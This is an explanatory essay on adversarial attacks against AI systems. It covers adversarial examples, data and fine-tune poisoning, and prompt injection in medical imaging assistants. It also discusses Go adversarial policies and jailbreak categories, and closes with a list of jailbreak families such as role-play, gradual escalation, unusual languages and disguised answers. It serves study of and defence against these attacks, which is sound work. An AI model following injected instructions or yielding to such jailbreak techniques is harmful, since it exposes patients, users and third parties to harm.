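# How AI systems can be misled or stripped of their safeguards, and how such weaknesses are disclosed

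## How models are trained and safeguarded, and what an attacker can reach

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and of what designers can do about it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the first attacks that used corrupted training data to those on a worm detector in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. In both, the attacker wanted the program to give a wrong answer. Large language models, which write text in reply to a request, brought a different problem, because their developers train them to refuse certain requests and some users try to get around the refusals.

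An attack can succeed in two ways. It can mislead a model, so that the model makes an error against the interest of the person using it, or it can strip the model of its safeguards, so that the model obeys a user against its developer's rules. Suppose hospital staff use an assistant built on a large language model to read scans and letters, summarise records and answer questions. If someone tampers with a scan so that the assistant overlooks a tumour, the assistant has been misled. If a user's prompts get it to help harm someone, it has done what that user wanted, but it has been stripped of its safeguards.

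### Parameters, loss and gradient

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text as numbers and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the formula, often many billions of them. No single parameter holds a readable rule such as "refuse this request", so an inspector cannot check a model line by line like ordinary software.

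Training requires a score for how wrong the model is, called the loss. For next-token prediction, the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01.

The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step the other way:

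new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The computer repeats this over batches of text until the average loss stops falling by much.

An attacker can use the same arithmetic to compute how the loss changes as the *input* changes, with the parameters held fixed, and then alter a scan slightly to make the correct diagnosis less likely. An attacker who can write to the training data can change which answer gives a low loss, and one who has the parameters can continue training the model towards a goal of their own.

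### From pretraining to deployment

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token in text from many websites and other sources. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Nobody can read that much text, and usually no single organisation controls all the sites it comes from. The result is a base model with broad abilities and no particular tendency to refuse requests.

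Safety training comes next, as part of broader training to follow instructions. People write a smaller set of good answers, including refusals, and the model is trained to imitate them. People then compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model is trained to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers use another AI system, working from written principles, to supply part of the feedback. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practices, states that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place. A model that refuses to explain something dangerous may therefore still have the knowledge to explain it.

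Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that the model writes in the same style. Safety training also works by updating the model's parameters, which is one reason later training can weaken it.

Once a model is deployed, its parameters usually stay fixed while its inputs vary. The hospital writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The software may also fetch documents for the model to read, or let it act through other programs. Engineers call a model that can act this way an agent. All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues see this as a root of many attacks, because the model has no separate channels for instructions and data.

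### Safeguards inside the model and around it

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from producing harmful output. Learned refusals are stored in the model's parameters, as are the effects of data filtering, in which developers remove dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. Filtering makes a model less useful for medicine, because text about pathogens serves vaccine research as well as weapons. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may piece together a filtered capability from harmless material, and that a user can put the missing knowledge back through the prompt or fine-tuning.

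Other safeguards operate outside the model. A safety classifier is a separate model that inspects requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful, though a stricter setting also blocks more harmless ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested the simplest arrangement, in which the classifier returns a fixed refusal to requests it classifies as unsafe and passes on the rest unchanged. Monitoring software looks for patterns across conversations, and human reviewers may examine what it flags. Access rules determine who may use which version of a model, for instance by requiring an identity check before a researcher receives one that refuses fewer requests.

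A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's intermediate calculations rather than its text. It falls between the two groups because it depends on the model's internals but is a separate part that an operator can switch off.

A person who receives a refusal from a commercial service often cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a separate filter. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems are themselves open to attack and may miss the same things as the model they monitor. Two safeguards that each stop nine attacks in ten would together let through one in a hundred if their failures were unrelated, but more if they tended to miss the same attacks.

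### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software connect to it. The developer can inspect traffic, close accounts, repair a weakness or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A hospital that runs such a model can place classifiers around its own copy to restrain its own users, but these do not restrain anyone else who downloads the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) states that a developer cannot impose access rules or control inputs and outputs when users hold the parameters. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) treats classifiers as useful at deployment but ineffective against changes to the parameters.

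Licence terms offer weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were put to military uses that the licence prohibited, and proposes that only verified researchers should be able to download the weights of the most capable systems.

Outsiders can sometimes change a hosted model, because some services sell fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the data and the developer keeps the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through such a service. It describes the same removal as far cheaper, and irreversible, once a model's weights are public.

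### Threat models and the NIST taxonomy

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Without one, the claim that a safeguard works is hard to interpret, because a filter that stops a curious employee for an afternoon may not stop a funded group that works for months.

The most widely useful scheme for sorting attacks is by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025. They first separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images. They then sort attacks by whether they happen during training or deployment, and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

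NIST recognises four goals for attacks on generative systems: making the service unusable (availability breakdown), making it perform wrongly (integrity violation), extracting private information (privacy compromise), and getting round restrictions on its use (misuse enablement). Only the first three apply to predictive systems, such as tumour detectors, because these have no restricted answers to unlock. Integrity violation roughly corresponds to misleading a model, and misuse enablement to stripping its safeguards. The correspondence fails when, for example, a planted instruction makes an assistant leak a patient's record. The assistant has been misled into acting against its user, but NIST classes the attack as a privacy compromise.

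Access, which NIST calls capability, takes four forms for generative systems:

- query access, meaning that the attacker can send requests to the model;
- resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read;
- training data control, over at least part of the data;
- model control, the power to change parameters, whether through downloaded weights or a fine-tuning service.

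A white-box attacker knows everything about a system, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker knows little and may only be able to send queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a hosted model, but researchers still test defences against white-box attackers because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should also withstand the others.

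The scheme has no separate dimension for an attacker's budget, though Vassilev and colleagues caution in their discussion that tests may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find. That caution matters when reading their sober account of the limits of mitigations. Widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on. Most defences are in use because they seemed to work when tried, and many looked strong until a new attack appeared. Training a system to withstand attack can also lower its ordinary accuracy.

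The taxonomy also reports limits on what any defence can achieve. One is that no model-based filter can block every impermissible output. Another is that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it, so safety training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves an opening. Because these results don't establish how long an attack takes to find, Vassilev and colleagues still favour testing, which can make attacks take more effort than many attackers will put in. They also advise designers to assume that the model will sometimes produce malicious output, and to limit what that output can reach.

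### One hospital assistant, five attacks

| Attack | Who attacks | Stage and access | Who is harmed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scan | Someone who handles the image before the assistant reads it | Deployment; control of the input | The patient | Misled |
| Pressing for forbidden help | The user | Deployment; query access | Usually someone outside the conversation | Stripped |
| Instruction hidden in a document | Whoever wrote or edited the document | Deployment; resource control | The patient, and the clinician who relies on the answer | Misled |
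| Corrupted training page | A stranger who publishes on the web | Pretraining; training data control | Patients wherever the model is in use | Misled |
| Later fine-tune | A supplier or insider who prepares the data | Fine-tuning; training data control | This hospital's patients | Misled, or stripped if the data teach compliance |

The altered scan is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. It contains no message, but changes that a radiologist may not notice affect the model's calculation enough to change its answer. Researchers have similarly made image recognisers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. The attacker must be able to modify the image file, and is more likely to succeed with access to the parameters of the model or a similar one.

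A user can try to get forbidden help from a model just by typing prompts. A way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards forbid is called a jailbreak. Unlike a doctor who notices that an assistant has missed a tumour, a user whose jailbreak works has no reason to report the failure, so the developer has to detect it without help from anyone in the conversation.

The hidden instruction is a prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that the model follows against its user's wishes. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this with images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, placing text in the images or in the accompanying prompt, without access to any model's parameters. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of 2024, missed 22% of lesions in the untouched images and 89% once the instruction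 was present. Of the four models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the fewest lesions under attack, but its rate still rose from 17% to 57%. Eighteen cases are few, and a tool that misses a sixth of visible cancers without an attack is not ready for a clinic anyway. But the attack requires little access, because scans often reach a hospital from outside practices, on an unprotected disc or through a server, and anyone along that route could add the text. For tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* rates this risk as often more pressing than corrupted training data.

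An attacker who corrupts a page in the training data may never need access to the hospital or its assistant. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the data raised harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. This modest rise would affect every institution that used the model. Poisoned data can also remove a model's safeguards. Vassilev and colleagues describe planted phrases that later work as a jailbreak for any request, so the stage of an attack does not determine whether it misleads a model or removes its safeguards.

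Poisoning the later fine-tune gives an attacker stronger control over fewer victims. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to real patient notes. The model recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases after training on sound answers and in 20.4% after training on poisoned ones. Recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. They report that medical examination scores barely changed, although the vaccine model fell from 73.6% to 69.9% on one test, more than the standard errors of about 0.7 points would readily explain. Few hospitals would suspect sabotage from a drop of that size. The attack required a substantial share of poisoned examples, so the likely attacker is a supplier or an insider. A hospital can also weaken its own assistant without any attacker,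 because fine-tuning on entirely harmless data sometimes erodes the refusals learned in safety training.

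## Adversarial examples: small changes that make a model err

The altered scan is the attack on the hospital assistant that mathematics describes most exactly. Let *x* be the original image, written as a list of pixel values, *y* its correct label and δ (delta) the change that an attacker adds. The altered image *x* + δ is an adversarial example if:

- δ is no larger than a stated limit, ε (epsilon);
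- the model gives *x* + δ a wrong label;
- the correct label of *x* + δ is still *y*.

The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The maximum norm, L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a given L2 limit allows a large change to a few pixels or a slight change to many.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network put an image in the wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image and network they tried. One small network that read handwritten digits got every training image wrong after changes averaging 0.058, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused it no errors. Images altered to fool one network also fooled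 others, which got between 2% and 87% of them wrong, depending on the pair of networks. An attacker can therefore sometimes use a substitute model to alter a medical scan so that it fools a hospital's model, without access to the hospital's model.

### Hard cases for the definition

The definition of an adversarial example only works for images whose labels people agree on. A handwritten mark halfway between a 4 and a 9 has no settled correct label, so if a tiny change switches the model's answer from one to the other, nobody can say that the model has erred. Even a perfect reader must change its answer somewhere between a clear 4 and a clear 9.

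A sticker on a stop sign causes the opposite problem. Drivers still read the sign correctly, so a model that misreads it has clearly made a mistake, but the sticker changes some pixels far more than any small ε allows. The usual solution is to replace the size limit with a set of permitted changes, such as any pattern within a patch of a certain area. The changes included in the set depend on the threat model.

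Suppose instead that snow covers half the sign and the model misreads it. This is not an adversarial example, because nobody altered the input on purpose, but the car may still crash. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks attribute both failures to models' reliance on superficial correlations, and urge researchers to study robustness more broadly. An attacker could also search through thousands of genuine photographs for one that the model misreads. The definition above would not cover this deliberate attack, because the photograph is unaltered.

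### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues thought that adversarial examples lay in "pockets" of the space of possible images that random sampling would hardly ever hit. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler cause that applies even to the most basic kind of model.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker may change each input by 0.02. If the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones, every change pushes the score the same way:

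10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0

If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the pushes cancel out. The typical total is then √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02, a hundred times smaller than the directed shift of 2.0. In a common type of classifier, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 2.0 could take the probability of the right answer from 73% to 27%. The directed shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number, so an attacker making the same small change to each input can shift the score further in a large image than in a small one.

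Engineers build neural networks largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore predicted that a single step along the gradient with respect to the input would fool them. On handwritten digits, one network misread 89.4% of the images altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Two copies of the network trained on images with random noise still misread 86.2% and 90.4% of the altered images, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

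The linear explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie in the same region of the input space, since many networks are exactly linear only within separate regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two images do not lie in the same region, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict form of the explanation. A looser form remains plausible, because a score can keep rising across many regions with different slopes, and the attack does work. Neither form explains why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily, or why different networks make the same mistakes.

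### Patterns that predict well but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, where *x* is an input and *y* is its label. This means the feature tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Some features are useful but not robust. They may be faint textures that people cannot see, but training a model only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

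To test this, the researchers slightly altered ordinary images until a standard model put each one in a different class, then labelled each image with that wrong class. A picture that anyone would recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
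|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, the same wrong label for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The strongest evidence is in the last row, where the model scored 43.7%. If every dog in the training data is labeled "cat", a model that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. This model must therefore have learned from the small alterations, and the same patterns must also be present in ordinary pictures of cats. This would explain why adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another, since two models trained on similar pictures will pick up similar faint patterns.

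The result has held up well. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently replicated the experiment. Researchers disagree about what the result means.

Goh suspected that altering an image towards "cat" might add a trace of visible cat features. He found a small effect with random labels and no evidence of one with fixed labels. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not carry over to other models and from which a new model learns nothing useful. He also showed that a model can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile features. At least some adversarial examples are therefore defects of a particular model. In their reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to exclude such defects. They claim that repairing them would not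 be enough. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) includes both kinds of adversarial example and calls the defects "adversarial bugs".

A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), disputes whether the fragile patterns should be called features at all. Li and colleagues extracted the patterns from small photographs and trained several kinds of model on them. A classifier trained in the usual way on labelled examples kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with the full images, while a diffusion model, which learns by restoring noisy images, kept 14.1%. With robust features, the classifier kept 88.0% and the diffusion model 86.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts tied to one method of training. This matters for theories of what models learn from images, but it does not make a hospital's classifier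 any safer, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut is open to attack whether or not another kind of model would have used it.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that fragile patterns may be less alien than they look, because many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a defender cannot filter them out as noise without also removing part of the recognisable object.

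### Adversarial training and its cost

If models learn fragile patterns because these lower the loss, an obvious remedy is to change the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats training as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of loss(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the loss on an image as large as possible. The defender then adjusts the parameters to make that worst loss small, which is the outer problem. In practice, the computer alters each image in a batch over several gradient steps, keeping the change within the limit, and then updates the parameters on the altered images with their correct labels. It repeats this throughout training, so it computes each new attack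 against the current parameters.

A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin implies that the gradient at the attacked image also shows how to reduce the worst-case loss, provided the attacker finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, because its loss has kinks and a computer can only approximate the worst case. The loss nevertheless fell steadily in the experiments.

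Using an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues cut their digit-reading network's error on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. But they trained and tested the network with the same simple attack. A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it is weak, and adaptive attacks have broken many such defences.

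Adversarial training is several times slower than ordinary training, because every update requires several extra passes through the network to find the attack. It can also reduce accuracy on untouched images, because a model trained to ignore fragile patterns loses information that would have helped. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this loss is not inevitable, and give an artificial example in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The loss is harder to avoid on photographs than on handwritten digits, where adversarial training slightly reduced ordinary errors, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

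RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers built to withstand attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested seventeen of these classifiers on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255, which is hard to see. Eleven of the models, published between 2020 and 2024 and not including the strongest, labelled 70% to 79% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, they labelled 39% to 54% correctly. Scores against a single, weaker attack were two to six points higher.

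Two of the eleven have the same design and size. The one from 2022 scored 75.3% on untouched photographs and 38.8% under attack, and the one from 2024 scored 79.1% and 53.1%. Better training methods improved both scores, so replacing one defended model with a more robust one does not always reduce accuracy. But progress is slow, and a model that still gets nearly half its images wrong after such a small change should not be the only safeguard against someone with a reason to tamper with a scan.

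### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, since a better attack may find what the tests missed. Randomized smoothing does give one, for a limited kind of change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, show it many copies of an image with different random noise added, and take the most common answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). If the classifier picks the top class with probability *p*A and the runner-up with probability *p*B, no change with an L2 size below *R* can alter the final answer:

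*R* = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is therefore 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof covers the worst case among all classifiers that fit these probabilities. Changing the image shifts all its noisy copies, and some may move into a region that the classifier assigns to another class. In the worst case, that region begins at a flat boundary at right angles to the change. With two classes, a change of size 0.3 could lower the top class's share from 90% to about 75% at worst, so that class would still win. Its share can fall to 50%, where the answer might flip, only once the change reaches 0.64. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, so the method applies to networks of any size.

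Cohen and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses on ImageNet in exchange for the guarantee. They used certified accuracy, the share of images that the model labels correctly and whose labels provably cannot change within the radius.

| Noise (σ) | Accuracy on untouched images | Certified accuracy, by L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0; 19% at radius 2.0 |
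| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the picture. The radii are also small. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change a thousand pixel values by about 5 steps out of 255 each, or all 150,528 values of a standard 224 by 224 pixel colour image by less than half a step each. The attack in the RobustBench comparison could move every value by 4 steps, an L2 size of about 6.

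The certificate covers only changes within its radius. A large sticker exceeds that radius, and a slight rotation of the image usually does too. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct, so a smoothed model can miss a tumour and still have a valid certificate. Nobody can compute *p*A and *p*B exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates them by running the model many times for each image. The guarantee therefore holds with a high probability that the user chooses.

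### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Image classifiers make mistakes even without an attacker, so adversarial errors might disappear once models become good enough. The board game Go is a severe test of this possibility because the best programs play far above human level, they trained to beat hostile opponents, and an opponent can only make legal moves.

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, evaluates positions with a neural network and looks ahead with a search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its parameters. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

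A program trained to beat the Go-playing system KataGo first won by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained the attacker again. The new attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then captured the entire ring because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and 72% when KataGo used ten million search visits per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but human experts learned its method and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

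KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Playing without search, the May 2023 version beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defense and two of their own by training new attackers against each.

| Repair | KataGo-style program's visits per move | New attacker's wins |
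|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions added, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
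| Different network design (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker's success rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as long. The separately trained attacker, which had less than 5% of the defender's training compute, almost never won at 4,096 visits. But after nine rounds of repair, the superhuman program still lost 42% of its games to a specialist attacker, so it had not learned the underlying idea. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against longer searches.

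The vision transformer also failed, although it processes the board differently from KataGo's usual network, which suggests that the network's design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took eighteen times as much computing as training the defender against them. Faster ways of finding varied attacks might therefore help, as might a defender that keeps learning while an attacker is still probing it. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring, differing in its size and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, and a novice can learn to guard against such attacks from a short explanation.

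## Jailbreaks: prompts that defeat a model's safeguards

A user jailbreaks a language model by using prompts alone to get help that the model is forbidden to give. Unlike KataGo, which lost to the ring attack because it misjudged the board, a jailbroken model has often understood the request correctly. It then answers accurately, and that accuracy makes the answer dangerous.

### What counts as a jailbreak

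An adversarial example causes a model to make a mistake, such as misdiagnosing an altered scan, whereas a jailbreak succeeds when the model performs a forbidden task correctly. If a safety classifier screens the user's prompts, a jailbreak prompt must also be an adversarial example for the classifier, making it label a harmful request as harmless. The model must still interpret the same prompt correctly.

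Disguising both requests and answers makes a model less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions under two attacks that use such disguises. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% without a disguise to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The researchers found the gap between the two attacks concerning because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

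A jailbreak also differs from a disagreement about policy. If a developer allows its model to discuss drugs and a parent thinks it shouldn't, the parent is objecting to the rule, and no safeguard has failed. But a chemist who rewords a harmless question until the model stops refusing it has used a jailbreak, even if the refusal was silly. Developers also choose not to guard against some behaviour. Anthropic, for example, publishes its models' system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them.

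People still disagree about whether particular cases count as jailbreaks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon published screenshots in which the model appeared to give information on hacking, chemistry and explosives. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction had failed. Anthropic told the trade publication SecurityWeek that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help.

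Anthropic's criterion conflates whether a safeguard failed with how much the failure helped anyone. Sending the model the same request in plain words separates the two. If the model refuses the plain version but answers the reworded one, a safeguard has failed, even if the answer is in textbooks. Screenshots of the reworded version alone are not enough to tell. Anthropic later used the term "jailbreak" more broadly than its spokesperson had. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of that month, described the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

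### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets answers that are very unlikely to do harm and are blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds that a universal jailbreak must work reliably on the vast majority of questions in a field and produce detailed, specific answers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) contrasts universal jailbreaks with a model saying something toxic once.

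Requests about computer security show how hard the borders are to draw. Suppose a user asks a model to find the security flaws in a program. The program's owner needs the answer to repair it, and a burglar needs the same answer to break in, so the wording may be identical. Anthropic divides such requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders;
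- high-risk dual use, which includes writing code that exploits a flaw and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss;
- low-risk dual use, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find;
- benign uses, such as repairing a known flaw.

The group that the user's question falls into therefore depends on how hard the flaw is to find. If a trick gets Fable 5 to find a flaw that older models also find, the jailbreak is minor. If no other model can find the flaw, the jailbreak is narrow and harmful. If the same trick also produces ransomware and working exploits for any target, the jailbreak is universal. A reader of the conversation cannot tell the first two groups apart without testing other models, and the classification will change as those models improve.

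Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 into identifying several flaws and, for one of them, writing code that showed how to exploit it. The finding led to the model's temporary suspension. Exploit writing is on Anthropic's high-risk list, but Anthropic judged the jailbreak minor because every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is a reasonable way to measure danger, since the attacker gained nothing new. However, the developer is judging how serious its own failure was by comparing its product with others, so the comparison needs an outside check.

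Universal jailbreaks cause the most concern because dangerous projects have many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketch a process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would raise it close to 100%. The sketch assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but the ten questions in their own tests varied in difficulty. One was jailbroken in four reports and another in more than thirty.

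The software developer Simon Willison objected that a partial jailbreak would also expose worrying gaps. He is right about any attacker who lacks only one step of a plan. The multi-step argument applies to novices, who would need help throughout and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

### Why safety training leaves openings

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations that researchers still use. They called the first competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and be helpful, but also to refuse harmful requests, and they penalise it for refusing harmless ones. Training balances these aims only on average across its examples, so a prompt that gives helpfulness more weight than it had in those examples can lead the model to answer a request it should refuse.

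The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining teaches a model to read a huge range of languages, formats and styles, while safety training covers far fewer of them and uses far fewer examples. A model may therefore be able to follow a request written in a form in which it has had little training to refuse.

The explanations point to different remedies. If thin coverage were the whole problem, developers could add refusals for more forms of request and lose little, but if the aims compete, a model that refuses more reliably will also turn away more innocent users. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the coverage explanation with evidence that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two explanations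 together as a prominent hypothesis and the causes of particular failures as still poorly understood.

Most known families of attack fit one explanation or the other. These exploit competing aims:

- Invented roles and stated good purposes exploit a model's training to accept the context that a user supplies.
- Demands about the form of an answer exploit its training to follow harmless-looking instructions, which may leave no room for a refusal.
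- Gradual escalation exploits its tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written.

And these exploit uneven coverage:

- Unusual languages, codes and styles exploit the lack of safety examples in forms that the model can read.
- Scattered requests exploit safeguards that judge each fragment separately.
- Disguised answers exploit filters that read an answer without the question.

Later training has reduced these weaknesses unevenly. In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models, found every model it tested "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". Cybersecurity Dive reported that some gave harmful answers without any attack. Refusal training alone still did little against stronger attacks that year. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of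 the jailbreak attempts.

Safeguards have improved most clearly in coverage, through separate classifiers trained on translated, reworded and restyled examples. With such classifiers, the same model blocked more than 95% of the attempts in a test that included kinds of attack the researchers had kept out of the training data. Classifiers that read the question and answer together have also made scattered requests and disguised answers harder to use. Competing aims are more difficult to resolve. A classifier avoids the conflict because it only has to judge, but the conflict returns when an operator decides how many innocent requests to block.

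### Layers of defence

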